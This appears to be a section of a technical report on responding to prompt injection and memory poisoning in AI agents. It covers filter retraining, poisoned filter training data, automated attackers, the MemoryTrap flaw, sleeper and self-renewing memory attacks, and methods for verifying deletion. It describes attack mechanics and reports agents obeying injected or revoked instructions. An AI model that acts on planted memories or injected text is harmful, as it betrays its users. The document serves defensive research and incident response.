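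Retraining can also reduce false positives. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. It later rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data from the revised rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. The work took several weeks.

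The Chinese security company Sangfor has automated most of the retraining process. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter that screens its customers' AI traffic for jailbreaks and harmful content. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models write about 4,000 training samples. A new version is ready in 16 to 24 hours and takes about two hours of staff time. The same job used to take 40 to 90 hours.

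Half of the samples are harmless, and many closely resemble the attacks. For instance, when Sangfor trained the filter to block help with gambling, the harmless samples included messages discouraging gambling. Without such examples, a filter could learn to block everything about the subject. The table compares Sangfor's original filter with later versions trained on two of the threats.

| Threat | Attacks detected, original filter | Attacks detected, retrained | False positives, original filter | False positives, retrained |
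|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original filter caught nearly all the harmful role-play, but only because it blocked most role-play of any kind. Retraining mainly reduced how often it blocked harmless role-play.

Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, and the models that write the samples handle such languages poorly. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it would need further work to recognise an attack that builds up over a conversation.

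### Poisoned training samples

Retraining a filter on observed attacks lets attackers influence what it learns. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues built their own version of the Rapid Response process and planted manipulated jailbreaks among those it collected, to corrupt the resulting filter. They needed to poison only 1% of the 6,000 training samples, which took just eighteen captured attacks because the process turned each into about three samples.

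Some of the poisoned filters raised false alarms about a chosen subject or format. One blocked 98% of harmless questions on professional law, and another blocked every multiple-choice question. Across five targeted subjects, the average false positive rate was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% on other subjects. A competitor or a vandal could use such an attack to make a product useless for one group of customers.

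Other poisoned filters missed attacks that contained a particular phrase or theme. One missed 96% of a set of harmful requests that contained the phrase, and 98% when they contained a related phrase that was absent from its training data. With a different theme, the filter missed 87%, compared with 6% after training on clean data.

Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues trained every filter, including the poisoned ones, until it classified at least 90% of held-out examples correctly for each attack strategy. They did not attack a live product. Before publishing, they informed the organisations they thought might be affected.

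### Vetting samples and releasing in stages

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a language model inspected each captured attack before the process made variants of it. The inspector missed 10.3% of the poisoned attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned attacks to get 18 past the inspector. Operators should discard a flagged attack instead of trying to clean it, because cleaning usually left traces of the manipulation or removed the entire text.

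For the second defence, the researchers replaced the model that writes variants with one Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. False positives on law questions fell from 98% to zero. They tested this only against attacks that cause false positives, using fixed attack texts, and they expect an attacker who adapts to do better. Poisoned samples placed directly in the training set also made filters miss attacks, so protecting the model that writes variants is not enough.

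Reviewers therefore need to check the finished samples as well as the captured attacks. An ordinary legal question labelled as an attack should look wrong to them. Sangfor has software compare every label with the text and requires staff to confirm the original examples. Ming and colleagues keep that human step because it makes the system harder to poison. Reviewers can also look for clusters of samples from one new account, although 18 samples are few enough for an attacker to spread over several accounts.

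Held-out tests should include harmless messages on many subjects and in many formats, and measure the false positive rate separately for each. If law questions make up 1% of traffic, blocking 98% of them raises the overall rate by only about one percentage point. Testing for deliberate blind spots is harder because the operator doesn't know the trigger. The operator can add harmless passages on various themes to known attacks and see whether detection suddenly drops.

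Sangfor sets its release conditions in advance, using the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false positives into one number from 0 to 100. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back for new samples, while one that fails by a smaller margin gets further training. After a second failure, staff take over.

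Sangfor also trains each version from the same base model, not from the previous version, so engineers can discard a bad version. However, the training set includes samples from every earlier round. If any turn out to be poisoned, engineers have to delete them before training again, or the fault will return in the next version.

A version that passes can first run in log-only mode beside the current filter. Reviewers should focus on messages that the two filters treat differently, where a poisoned subject would appear as a cluster of new blocks. The operator can then use the new filter for a small share of customers and keep the old one ready.

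### Retraining the agent in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI also searches for attacks on its Atlas browser before criminals find them, and retrains the agent's own model. It trained an automated attacker through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This work produced the email that made the agent send a resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the text, repeating this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI has an advantage in finding weaknesses first because outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning. Some of the attacks led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps.

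OpenAI then trains the model on attacks that still work, so that it learns to ignore them and finish the user's task. In the resignation email attack, for example, the agent should read the message and still write the out-of-office reply. Engineers also use the attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and the software limits around it. OpenAI released a retrained model to all Atlas users in December 2025.

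OpenAI called the early results promising but did not report attack success rates before and after the update, the number of attacks found, or the time from discovery to repair. It also did not measure the effect on harmless tasks. OpenAI said it could use the same process to respond to attacks by outsiders, but its example came from its own attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives figures for a later, stronger automated attacker of the same name, but not for Atlas. In an indirect injection test, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. One kind of direct injection that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time then worked less than 10% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection test, the new model failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier.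 OpenAI found no loss of ability on ordinary tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI ran the test in new scenarios, but GPT-Red had helped train the model, and a different attacker may find other weaknesses. Willison still thinks this kind of training makes injections much harder to carry out.

A filter is easier to replace than an agent's model. If a new filter blocks too much, engineers can restore the old one without changing how the agent works. A retrained model may behave differently on any task, so it needs broader testing, but it may resist an attack that the filter misses.

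Anthropic measured both kinds of improvement in tests of a browser agent.

| Model | No extra safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The figures are attack success rates. Replacing the safeguards around Sonnet helped more than switching to the more resistant Opus, and doing both worked best.

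Most operators rent their model and can't retrain it, but they can report attacks to the supplier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of these reports led OpenAI to retrain parts of its classifiers.

### What to record about a captured attack

A good record lets another team reproduce the attack, write variants and test a repair. It can be much shorter than the forensic copy that investigators keep, and it should leave out data about the victim that these tasks don't require.

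| What to record | Why | Whether to share it |
|---|---|---|
| The hostile text in its original format | To write variants and test the filter | After removing personal details |
| How it arrived, such as by email or web page | To test the right part of the system | Yes |
| The user's request and the tools available | To reproduce the attack | In general terms |
| What the agent did | To distinguish successful attacks from blocked ones | In general terms |
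| Model and filter versions, and the filter's score | To see whether a later version fixes the problem | Usually |
| Source account and time | To notice many samples from one source | No |
| Who confirmed the attack, and why | To keep mislabelled and poisoned samples out | Only that someone confirmed it |
| Similar harmless messages | To limit false positives | After rewriting them |
| Whether the sample is for training or testing | To keep the test fair | Yes |

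The record also needs a severity rating, so that developers know which attacks to work on first. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it requires, and how easily other people could find it. The last three scores would also suit prompt injection. An operator could replace the first with a rating of what the hijacked agent could reach, since an injection gives the attacker the agent's access.

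### Sharing attacks without personal data

Privacy rules can prevent even two services in the same company from exchanging prompts. A flagged message may be a false positive that contains a customer's private business, and a real attack may include the victim's name or account number. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose sharing a fingerprint of the message instead. Software at the service that detected the attack creates it as follows:

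1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The main tests used 768 numbers.
3. It replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips some of these bits at random.

The probability of keeping a bit is e^α / (e^α + 1), where a higher α means less noise and less privacy. At α = 2, the software keeps each bit about 88% of the time and flips about 92 of the 768. If two services fingerprint the same text separately, their results will differ in about 161 bits on average, whereas two random fingerprints differ in about 384. A service can therefore search its logs for similar attacks by counting the bits that differ.

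Gill and colleagues tested whether the fingerprints could match attacks with reworded versions. At α = 2, the F1 score was 94 out of 100, compared with 77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. At α = 0.25, the noise caused 821 false matches and 97 missed matches, compared with 36 false and 54 missed at α = 3. In a simulation of large company logs, accuracy was 79.2%, or 93% of the accuracy without privacy protection.

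Gill and colleagues consider it practically impossible to reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. But their mathematical guarantee applies to each bit and is much weaker for all 768 bits together. Somebody who suspects that a customer wrote a certain message could also fingerprint it and look for a match. Operators should therefore restrict who receives fingerprints and how long they keep them.

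The design also lets services share which tools the agent used and the region where the attack occurred. Gill and colleagues treat these details as non-private, but an unusual tool in a small region could identify a single customer. Reporting broader categories would reduce that risk.

A fingerprint helps other teams find an attack in their logs, but they need the attack's text to write variants of it. Before sharing that text, an operator can have a model rewrite it with invented people and companies, test the new version on an isolated copy of the agent to confirm it still works, and have a person check it for private details.

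## Where poisoned memory survives a reset

Retraining a filter may stop the next attack, but it doesn't remove hostile text that an agent has already saved, so responders have to find that text and every copy of it. MemoryTrap, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, shows how many places they may need to search. Cisco discovered the flaw and reported it to Anthropic, which has since fixed it.

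### What MemoryTrap changed on a developer's computer

Claude Code keeps notes on a developer's preferences and projects in memory files. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the model's standing instructions, so the model treated them as rules.

In Cisco's demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up an untrusted code repository and approved its offer to install the software packages the project needed. A script that ran during the installation then made three changes:

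- It overwrote the memory file of every project on the computer.
- It altered the global settings for hooks, which are commands that run automatically. The new hook ran before every prompt and added its output to what the model read.
- It changed the user's command-line settings so that Claude Code's memory feature came back on at every launch, even if the user had turned it off.

The attacker's text therefore survived new sessions, a switch to another project and a restart of the computer. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, it recommended putting it directly in the project's source code and gave no security warning.

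Cisco demonstrated this on a single user's computer. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler explained that agents that share context might also carry a poisoned record into another user's chat or pass it to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. Once an agent has mixed the record with trusted information, investigators may struggle to trace it.

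Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, stopped Claude Code from loading user memories into the standing instructions. A member of the Cisco team, writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, called this the right fix for the path the team had found. But Cisco describes no change to hooks or command-line settings, so installing the update probably wouldn't have undone any changes an attacker had already made to a computer.

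Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This limit is reasonable, because a hostile script with the user's permissions can do plenty of damage without an AI agent, but it means the user's own organisation has to clean up after an attack.

### Where one record can end up

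The support agent in the invented incident saved a note that one sender's refunds needed no approval. Suppose responders had missed the note and found it a week later. By then it could be in all of these places:

| Place | How the note gets there | Effect of deleting the note | Effect of clearing the whole memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The agent saves it | Removes it | Removes it |
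| Summary | Software condenses the week's notes | None | Removes it only if the summary is in the same store |
| Search index | Software converts the note into numbers for searching | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |
| Plan or cache in an open session | The agent reads the note while handling a ticket | None | None until the session ends |
| Instruction file | The agent copies the rule into its standing procedures | None | None |
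| Another agent's memory | A billing agent reads the note and saves its own version | None | None unless the agents share a store |
| Backup | Software copies the store every night | None | None |

Products differ in what their "clear memory" command deletes. An operator can test this before an incident by planting a harmless, unusual phrase, letting the system run for a few days, clearing the memory and searching for the phrase.

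Some memory systems copy information by design, storing it as raw messages, extracted facts and compressed notes, according to *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026). *Forget the Lineage* (2026) measured how often a small model copied secrets while writing memories. The exact secret appeared in a later memory for 14 of 35 planted secrets, and the topic appeared for 22. Copies may also remain in unused parts of the database file.

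Shared files can carry harmful goals to later agents even when the memory feature is off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which some agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals passed those goals on this way.

### What deletion left behind in experiments

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion while a session was still open. In 280 sessions, an agent received information from its memory or a tool and used it in answers, summaries or plans. The researchers then deleted the memory record and gave the agent a new task. The information reappeared in 86% to 100% of sessions, depending on the set of tests, the same rates as without deletion.

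Part of the problem was the cache, where the software stores the model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. When the researchers removed only the part of the cache that held the target, the information still leaked in up to 93% of sessions in one set, because the calculations for later text had already used it.

Telling the agent to forget was less effective than it first appeared. In one set of tests, it cut the leak rate from 86% to 38% when the researchers gave the agent a single task. But when they tried six different questions on a sample of 30 sessions, including one that asked what the agent had been told to forget, at least one question recovered the information in every session.

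Yao and colleagues also had an agent choose between two similar providers after a user had revoked an earlier wish to avoid one of them. An agent that had never received the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the memory record was deleted, the agent avoided it 100% of the time but never mentioned the preference, so searching its answers for the deleted text would have found nothing. Fully resetting the session brought the rate back to 32%, as did replaying the session without the preference.

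Ending the session does not remove information that the system has saved in a summary. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, had software copy it into a summary, and deleted the original message. A single direct question recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used different kinds of data. Matched agents that had never received the secret did not produce it in any case.

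The summary in this test was a word-for-word copy, so the high rate is unsurprising. A harder version left only the secret's three parts, in separate records, along with a rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the whole secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers removed everything derived from the original, but their software had a complete record of how the data was derived, which few operators will have.

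Both experiments mainly tested private information and preferences. A hostile instruction may behave differently, but it is copied in the same way. Lin and colleagues describe a related study in which an agent had developed new skills from harmful ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance, and also removing the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

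### How well planted memories last

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's shared memory store. These records mislead the agent when it later helps another user, and clearing that user's chat history would not remove them.

MINJA's high success rates come from largely idealised tests, as *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) objected, so they are a poor estimate of the risk to a particular product. The same paper notes that content moderation and memory sanitisation failed against MINJA because its records look like plausible reasoning, so responders can't rely on a filter to find them.

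A sleeper memory is a false memory that has no visible effect until an assistant recalls it in a later conversation. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed hostile text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then had assistants read the documents and decide what to remember about the user. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence an agent's actions.

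Once retrieved in a later conversation, a false memory led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. For systems in which separate software manages the memory, the researchers calculated that the attack succeeded at all three stages (saving, retrieval and use) and changed the assistant's conversational behaviour as intended in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests. Such software may save a memory after the conversation has moved on, so if responders clear the store too early, a new entry may appear minutes later.

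Some planted memories renew themselves. In the *Zombie Agents* experiments (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the hostile text made an agent return to the attacker's web page and save the text again. One type of agent kept only its most recent history, so old text normally dropped out. The renewed text was still in that history after more than 20 further tasks, while ordinary injections had disappeared.

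A second type of agent stored memories in a searchable database. After 300 tasks that exposed the agent to the page, its database held about 240 hostile copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that simple deduplication software would stop an attack that needs hundreds of identical entries. The criticism of the database test is fair, but the agent with the short history needed only three exposures.

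The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, and roughly 3% to 15% of the time when it condensed experiences into lessons before saving them. The attacks that still succeed are a problem for responders, because a reworded instruction is harder to find by searching for the original text.

### Correcting the agent in conversation

A user who notices odd behaviour will often just tell the agent to stop. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested whether that works by planting memories that made agents choose a risky tool over a safe one, then correcting the agents in the conversation. With all three models and both software frameworks tested, the agents went back to the risky tool in every trial once a later task retrieved the memory. Agents with an empty or harmless memory never chose it.

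The correction test ran in one continuous session, so the earlier conversation might have contributed to the behaviour. In separate tests, the researchers cleared the conversation before each task. The agents still used the risky tool every time, even after more than 30 rounds, so memory alone was enough to keep the behaviour going.

Even with 100 harmless memories stored beside the single hostile one, the attack succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials. Condensing text before saving it cut the share of attacks that got into memory to between 61% and 64%, but every attack that got in still worked. A support team shouldn't close a case just because the agent has apologised and promised to behave differently.

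### Records marked as revoked

Some memory systems keep an outdated record and mark it as invalid, which preserves the history for audits. CoSAI's memory playbook similarly lets analysts relabel a bad record instead of deleting it. Relabeling is safe only if the software checks the label whenever the agent reads from memory.

In September 2026, Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. They loaded each with a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a current one that prohibited it. Nine models then chose an action in nine scenarios, such as exporting personal data or deleting backups. In some tests, the researchers wrote the policy change directly into the system's records. In others, they supplied ordinary text announcing the change, and the system had to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

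| System | Change written directly | Change announced in text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy every time | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0, default settings | Withheld the revoked policy | Recorded no revocations and kept both policies |
| mem0, filter turned off | Returned the revoked policy every time | Recorded no revocations and kept both policies |
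| langmem | Deleted the revoked policy | Recorded no revocations and kept both policies |
| cognee | Deleted the revoked policy | Recorded no revocations and kept both policies |
| Zep | Not possible in this system | Recorded 6 of 9 revocations but hid them from applications |

Deletion and mem0's default filter both worked when the revocation was explicit. No system enforced every revocation it had to infer from text. An operator should therefore mark or delete a poisoned record directly rather than rely on a message telling the agent the record is wrong.

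When the system had correctly marked a policy as revoked but still returned it, the models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, with no clear link to capability. The models received both policies without the label, and the revoked one always ranked first in the search results. Shen and colleagues think it ranked first because its wording was more absolute.

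Adding an instruction to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the models couldn't identify which facts were outdated. A filter that withheld marked records before they reached the model reduced it to zero.

Most of these records were an organisation's old policies, not an attacker's text. In one scenario that was closer to a prompt injection, a revoked record contained an order to grant access. The models obeyed it in 63.9% of trials without the filter and in none with it.

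The filter stopped working once an agent had saved its own conclusion. In another experiment on Graphiti, agents that had acted on a revoked policy wrote their decision into memory as a new record. Nothing marked the new record as invalid, so the filter let it through. When the researchers forced the system to store the decision, 71.6% of the next agents took the unsafe action. With its normal saving process, Graphiti kept only 22 of 358 decisions as current records, and 7.5% of the next agents took the unsafe action.

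A second agent is also a weak check if it reads the same memory. In one experiment, a reviewing agent repeated the first agent's unsafe choice in 341 of 354 cases. Filtering every agent's memory reads prevented all the unsafe choices in that experiment. An operator who filters reads only for the agent that caused the incident leaves the others exposed to the poisoned memory.

### How researchers test for reappearance

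Lin and colleagues propose a standard called verified forgetting. The operator lists the content to remove, the stores and access routes to check, and the kinds of question to ask. The content counts as forgotten if the probability that a question exposes it is at most ε, a limit set before testing. This standard is more useful than confirmation that the software deleted a record, but it covers only the stores and questions on the list.

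The recommended test for deleted content uses direct questions, reworded ones, questions on related subjects and conversations of several turns. It should also check that the content was accessible before deletion. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the questions were poor. A matched agent that never received the content shows how often the same answer would appear anyway.

A memory search can miss a surviving record. *MemCut* (2026) tested clean-up methods that search memory for evidence of a secret, collect 20 candidate messages and delete ten of them. Such a method can fail if the search misses the evidence or if the software picks the wrong messages to delete. Responders should therefore search the whole store directly, instead of relying on the few results that the agent's own search returns.

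Automatic scoring can also hide a leak. Saleh and colleagues found that two models appeared to reveal nothing because the scoring software didn't read the part of the reply where they had put the secret. One model's full replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases.

### Checking a reset

After copying the evidence, responders should first run the following procedure on an isolated copy of the system, with stand-in tools that record the agent's attempted actions without carrying them out.

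1. Reproduce the problem. Give the agent the task that triggered the bad behaviour before clearing anything. If nothing happens, try other wordings until the behaviour appears, because a test that can't detect the poisoned memory can't confirm its removal.
2. Block new writes. Turn off memory saving in every session, pause any background software that writes memories and discard its queue. Block the hostile page or sender as well. Saleh and colleagues showed why this matters during testing: when one model could save a secret it had just recovered, later sessions produced it in 76 of 76 cases, compared with 64 without the new write.
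3. Clear every copy. End all open sessions and discard their plans and caches. Delete the record and everything derived from it, then rebuild summaries and the search index from clean sources. Compare instruction files, hooks and start-up settings with versions from before the attack. Check the memories of other agents that read the record, and label affected backups so that nobody restores them by mistake.
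4. Start a fresh session with no earlier conversation. Leave memory reading on, since an agent that can't read its memory will pass the test whatever is in there. For a coding agent, restart the program and try a second project too.
5. Repeat the triggering task many times, along with reworded and related tasks. Check the tool calls as well as the answers, and compare them with those of a clean agent. If a surviving instruction works 15% of the time, ten runs have a 20% chance of missing it, assuming the runs are independent. Twenty runs reduce that to 4%.
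6. Search for the content in every store and file, and in the agent's full replies. Look for the exact text and for its distinctive parts, such as an address or account name. A person should also read the summaries and saved lessons, where the instruction may survive in different words.

If the content turns up, responders should add its location to their list and go back to step 3. If it doesn't, they can turn memory saving back on in the isolated copy, run several ordinary sessions and repeat the last two steps, because any poisoned content they missed may only become visible once the agent can save it again.

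## Choosing which memories to delete

Wiping an agent's whole memory store removes every poisoned record, along with everything useful the agent has saved. Responders who delete selectively keep more of the useful records but may miss a poisoned one. Either way, they should save a copy of the store first. Hidden copies of poisoned records may also survive elsewhere.

### Agents that repaired their own memory

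*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error, poisoned memories that are missed and legitimate memories that are lost. It has 310 cases set in everyday, office and technical work, each with seven checkpoints. In one case, an attacker plants a rule that lets a smart-home assistant send details of the owner's locks and cameras to a repair service without asking again.

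| Stage | Checkpoint | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The memory system accepts a new record | 91.1% of all cases |
| Writing | The hostile content is in the store afterwards | 84.2% of all cases |
| Harm | The agent recalls it during a later task | 76.1% of all cases |
| Harm | The agent bases a decision on it | 53.7% of all cases |
| Harm | An outside service records the harmful result | 50.3% passed all five checkpoints so far |
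| Repair | The hostile content is gone or harmless | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| Repair | Every required good memory survives | 62.5% of poisoned cases |

The harm and repair stages started from separate copies of the same poisoned store. The researchers ran every case in 24 configurations, which combined two agent programs, four memory systems and three models.

The agent repaired its own memory. A standard prompt told it to compare its memory with trusted files, delete or correct only what it had confirmed to be unsafe, and keep the rest, but didn't identify the poisoned record. The agent passed both repair checkpoints in 56.1% of poisoned cases. The other three rates below are inferred from the published averages.

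| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Poison removed, good memories kept | 56.1% |
| Poison removed, good memories lost | 30.2% |
| Poison left, good memories kept | 6.4% |
| Poison left, good memories lost | 7.3% |

More than two-thirds of the failed repairs removed the poison but also lost something useful. An operator who checked only for the poison would have counted these repairs as successes.

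The results varied widely between configurations. These are the shares of poisoned cases in which GPT-5.5 passed both repair checkpoints:

| Memory system | OpenClaw agent | Hermes agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own memory files | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

Of the 24 configurations, both the best and the worst used A-MEM. The worst combined it with Hermes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and succeeded in only 21.2% of cases. An operator therefore can't predict how well an agent will repair its memory just by knowing which memory system it uses, and has to test the whole configuration.

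The preservation checkpoint is strict, since losing a single required memory fails it. Each configuration ran each case only once, and a language model judged most of the checkpoints. Its verdicts matched those of two human reviewers about 91% of the time. The rates are for agents that an operator asked to clean up after themselves. Trained staff with access logs might do much better, but Chen and colleagues did not test them.

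### Four ways to clean one store

Suppose an AI agent's memory store holds 2,000 records, 12 of them planted by an attacker. The agent saves 40 records a day, the operator has a snapshot from nine days ago, and 300 of the records came from web pages. Responders know that some records were planted, but not which ones.

| Method | Records deleted | Good records lost | Poisoned records left |
|---|---|---|---|
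| Wipe everything | 2,000 | 1,988 | 0 |
| Roll back to the snapshot | 360 | 348 | 0, if all the poison came later |
| Delete all records from web pages | 300 | 290 | 2, if ten came from web pages |
| Rank records by their effect on the bad output and delete the top 20 | 20 | 9 | 1, if the top 20 include 11 of the 12 |

A rollback removes all the poisoned records only if the snapshot predates the first one. If the attacker planted one of the 12 ten days ago, restoring the snapshot will leave it in place. Responders can choose an older snapshot to be safer, but they lose about 40 more records for each extra day they go back. They may have to go back a long way if the poison includes a sleeper memory.

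Deleting memories by source doesn't require a date, but it misses poisoned records that arrived by another route. The two surviving records might have come from an email, or the agent might have written them itself. Shen and colleagues found that an agent that acts on a bad record can save its conclusion as an ordinary new record. Unless the software also logs what the agent had read, the new record's source will be listed as the agent, not the web page.

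Responders can combine the two methods by deleting only the web records from the last nine days. If web pages supplied 15% of recent records, as they did for the whole store, there are 54 of these. Deleting them removes the same ten poisoned records but loses 44 good ones instead of 290. The other two poisoned records remain.

### Deletion by source in memorywire

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, tested deletion by source against six other clean-up procedures. Memorywire is a common format for saving, finding and deleting memories in different products, and each record can include its source. For the test, Munirathinam put 30 poisoned records of five types into a store, applied each procedure and calculated a recovery score:

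score = 2EU / (E + U) × R

E measures how much of the poison the procedure removes, U how much useful memory it keeps, and R how well the store resists the poison's return. The first part is the harmonic mean of E and U, which is low if either is low. A full wipe scores zero because it keeps nothing useful, and doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison.

In the hypothetical store, deleting the web records removes 10 of the 12 poisoned records and keeps 1,698 of the 1,988 good ones. This scores 0.84 if every good record is equally useful and the poison never returns. The rollback scores 0.90 if the snapshot is clean.

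In Munirathinam's test, deleting every record from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of the seven results. A procedure based on the content detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036. Those detectors flag typical injection wording and leaked secrets, but the poison was plausible false statements.

Deleting memories by source removed four of the five types of poison. It failed when a record from a trusted source contained hostile instructions alongside legitimate content. Every other automatic procedure either failed on these records too or destroyed the legitimate content. For example, a record might contain a supplier's correct delivery address followed by a false rule about payments. Deleting the record to remove the rule would also remove the address. Memorywire's recovery tool quarantines such records so that a person can review them.

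Munirathinam created the format, the recovery tool and the benchmark, and acknowledges that the result is therefore a self-evaluation. The ranking of the procedures is plausible, but the score of 0.64 may not carry over to other stores. The score depends on accurate source labels, which an operator has only if the software recorded them from the start. Operators also can't use the score to decide when a wipe is the right choice, because its formula always gives a wipe zero.

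Some products make selective deletion difficult. Cognee's public interface didn't return the identifier that Munirathinam's software needed to delete a single record. In the software that connected memorywire to mem0, Letta and Cognee, an expiry command with no conditions matched every record, so leaving out the conditions by mistake could delete everything. Memorywire's recovery tool can list the records it would delete before deleting anything, and its deletions are reversible by default. Operators should look for both features in any tool they use.

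### Rebuilding memories from clean inputs

A source label usually covers only one step. If the agent reads a web page, saves a note and later condenses the note into a summary, the summary's label may not mention the page. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes an agent that records the inputs to everything it saves, so software can trace a malicious file to every memory that depends on it. The software deletes those memories and then repeats the steps that wrote them, leaving out the malicious input.

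In one test, a travel assistant read a hostile file and saved a note to consult a restricted document about reimbursements. It also saved correct information about a contractor's meal allowance. The software deleted four dependent records and repeated two writing steps. The assistant then used the public travel policy again and still had the meal allowance information.

Uyar compared this method, called selective replay, with simpler ones on eight sequences of tasks. The results below are for openly hostile instructions stored in a searchable memory.

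| Method | Attack still works | Later questions that need good memories, answered correctly | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Full reset | No | 0% | 8 |
| Delete dependent records without replay | No | 0% | 8 |
| Rollback, then repeat later sessions | No | 75% | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 |

Selective replay needed one more model call than a full reset, while rollback needed nine more because it repeated everything after the snapshot. When an agent kept a running summary instead of separate records, the software couldn't safely repeat individual steps, so it used rollback every time.

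The operator of the invented store could use the same approach after restoring the snapshot, having the agent reprocess the last nine days' clean sessions to recover some of the 348 good records. Reprocessing might also separate a correct address from a false payment rule, as long as the address came from a clean input.

However, Uyar gave the software the malicious input in advance, so the test covers the repair but not the search for that input. The agent could only search and read local files, and Uyar confirmed the results with a real language model in only two of the task sequences. An agent that also reads email and calls other agents would need much more complete records.

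### Finding the records that caused the harm

Responders who don't have good source records can look for the memories that change the agent's behaviour. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this with a counterfactual test, which means removing a memory and checking whether the harm would still have happened. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect harmful events. For each one, the software needs the user's request, the bad output and the memories the agent retrieved.
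2. Remove one of those memories and run the request again. If the log doesn't list the retrieved memories, the software repeats the search without the removed one.
3. Compare the outputs. The harm score h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The memory's influence is h(original output) − h(new output), so it is 1 if removing the memory stopped the harm.
4. Put the memory back and test the next one. After testing all the events, add up each memory's influence.
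5. Give each memory a second score for how strongly it contradicts other memories on similar subjects.
6. Put both scores on the same scale and combine them, with a weight of 0.6 for influence and 0.4 for contradiction. Delete the memories with the highest totals and test the agent again.

The software deletes nothing until it has analysed every event, because an early deletion could change the results of later tests.

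Tan and colleagues tried the method on two agents that they had poisoned with MINJA. One gave wrong answers to questions containing the word "food". The other bought a product of the attacker's choice when a user wanted a toothbrush. The table gives attack success rates across three models.

| Clean-up method | Question-answering agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% to 70% | 80% to 83% |
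| Delete the same number of records at random | 49% to 74% | 78% to 87% |
| Use only the influence score | 28% to 34% | 46% to 48% |
| Use both scores | 0% to 10% | 0% |

The combined method did very well here, but changing the influence score's weight from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 left attack success rates between 19% and 40%. The researchers compared the weights on the same two agents, so 0.6 may not suit another system. They also didn't report how many good records the method deleted.

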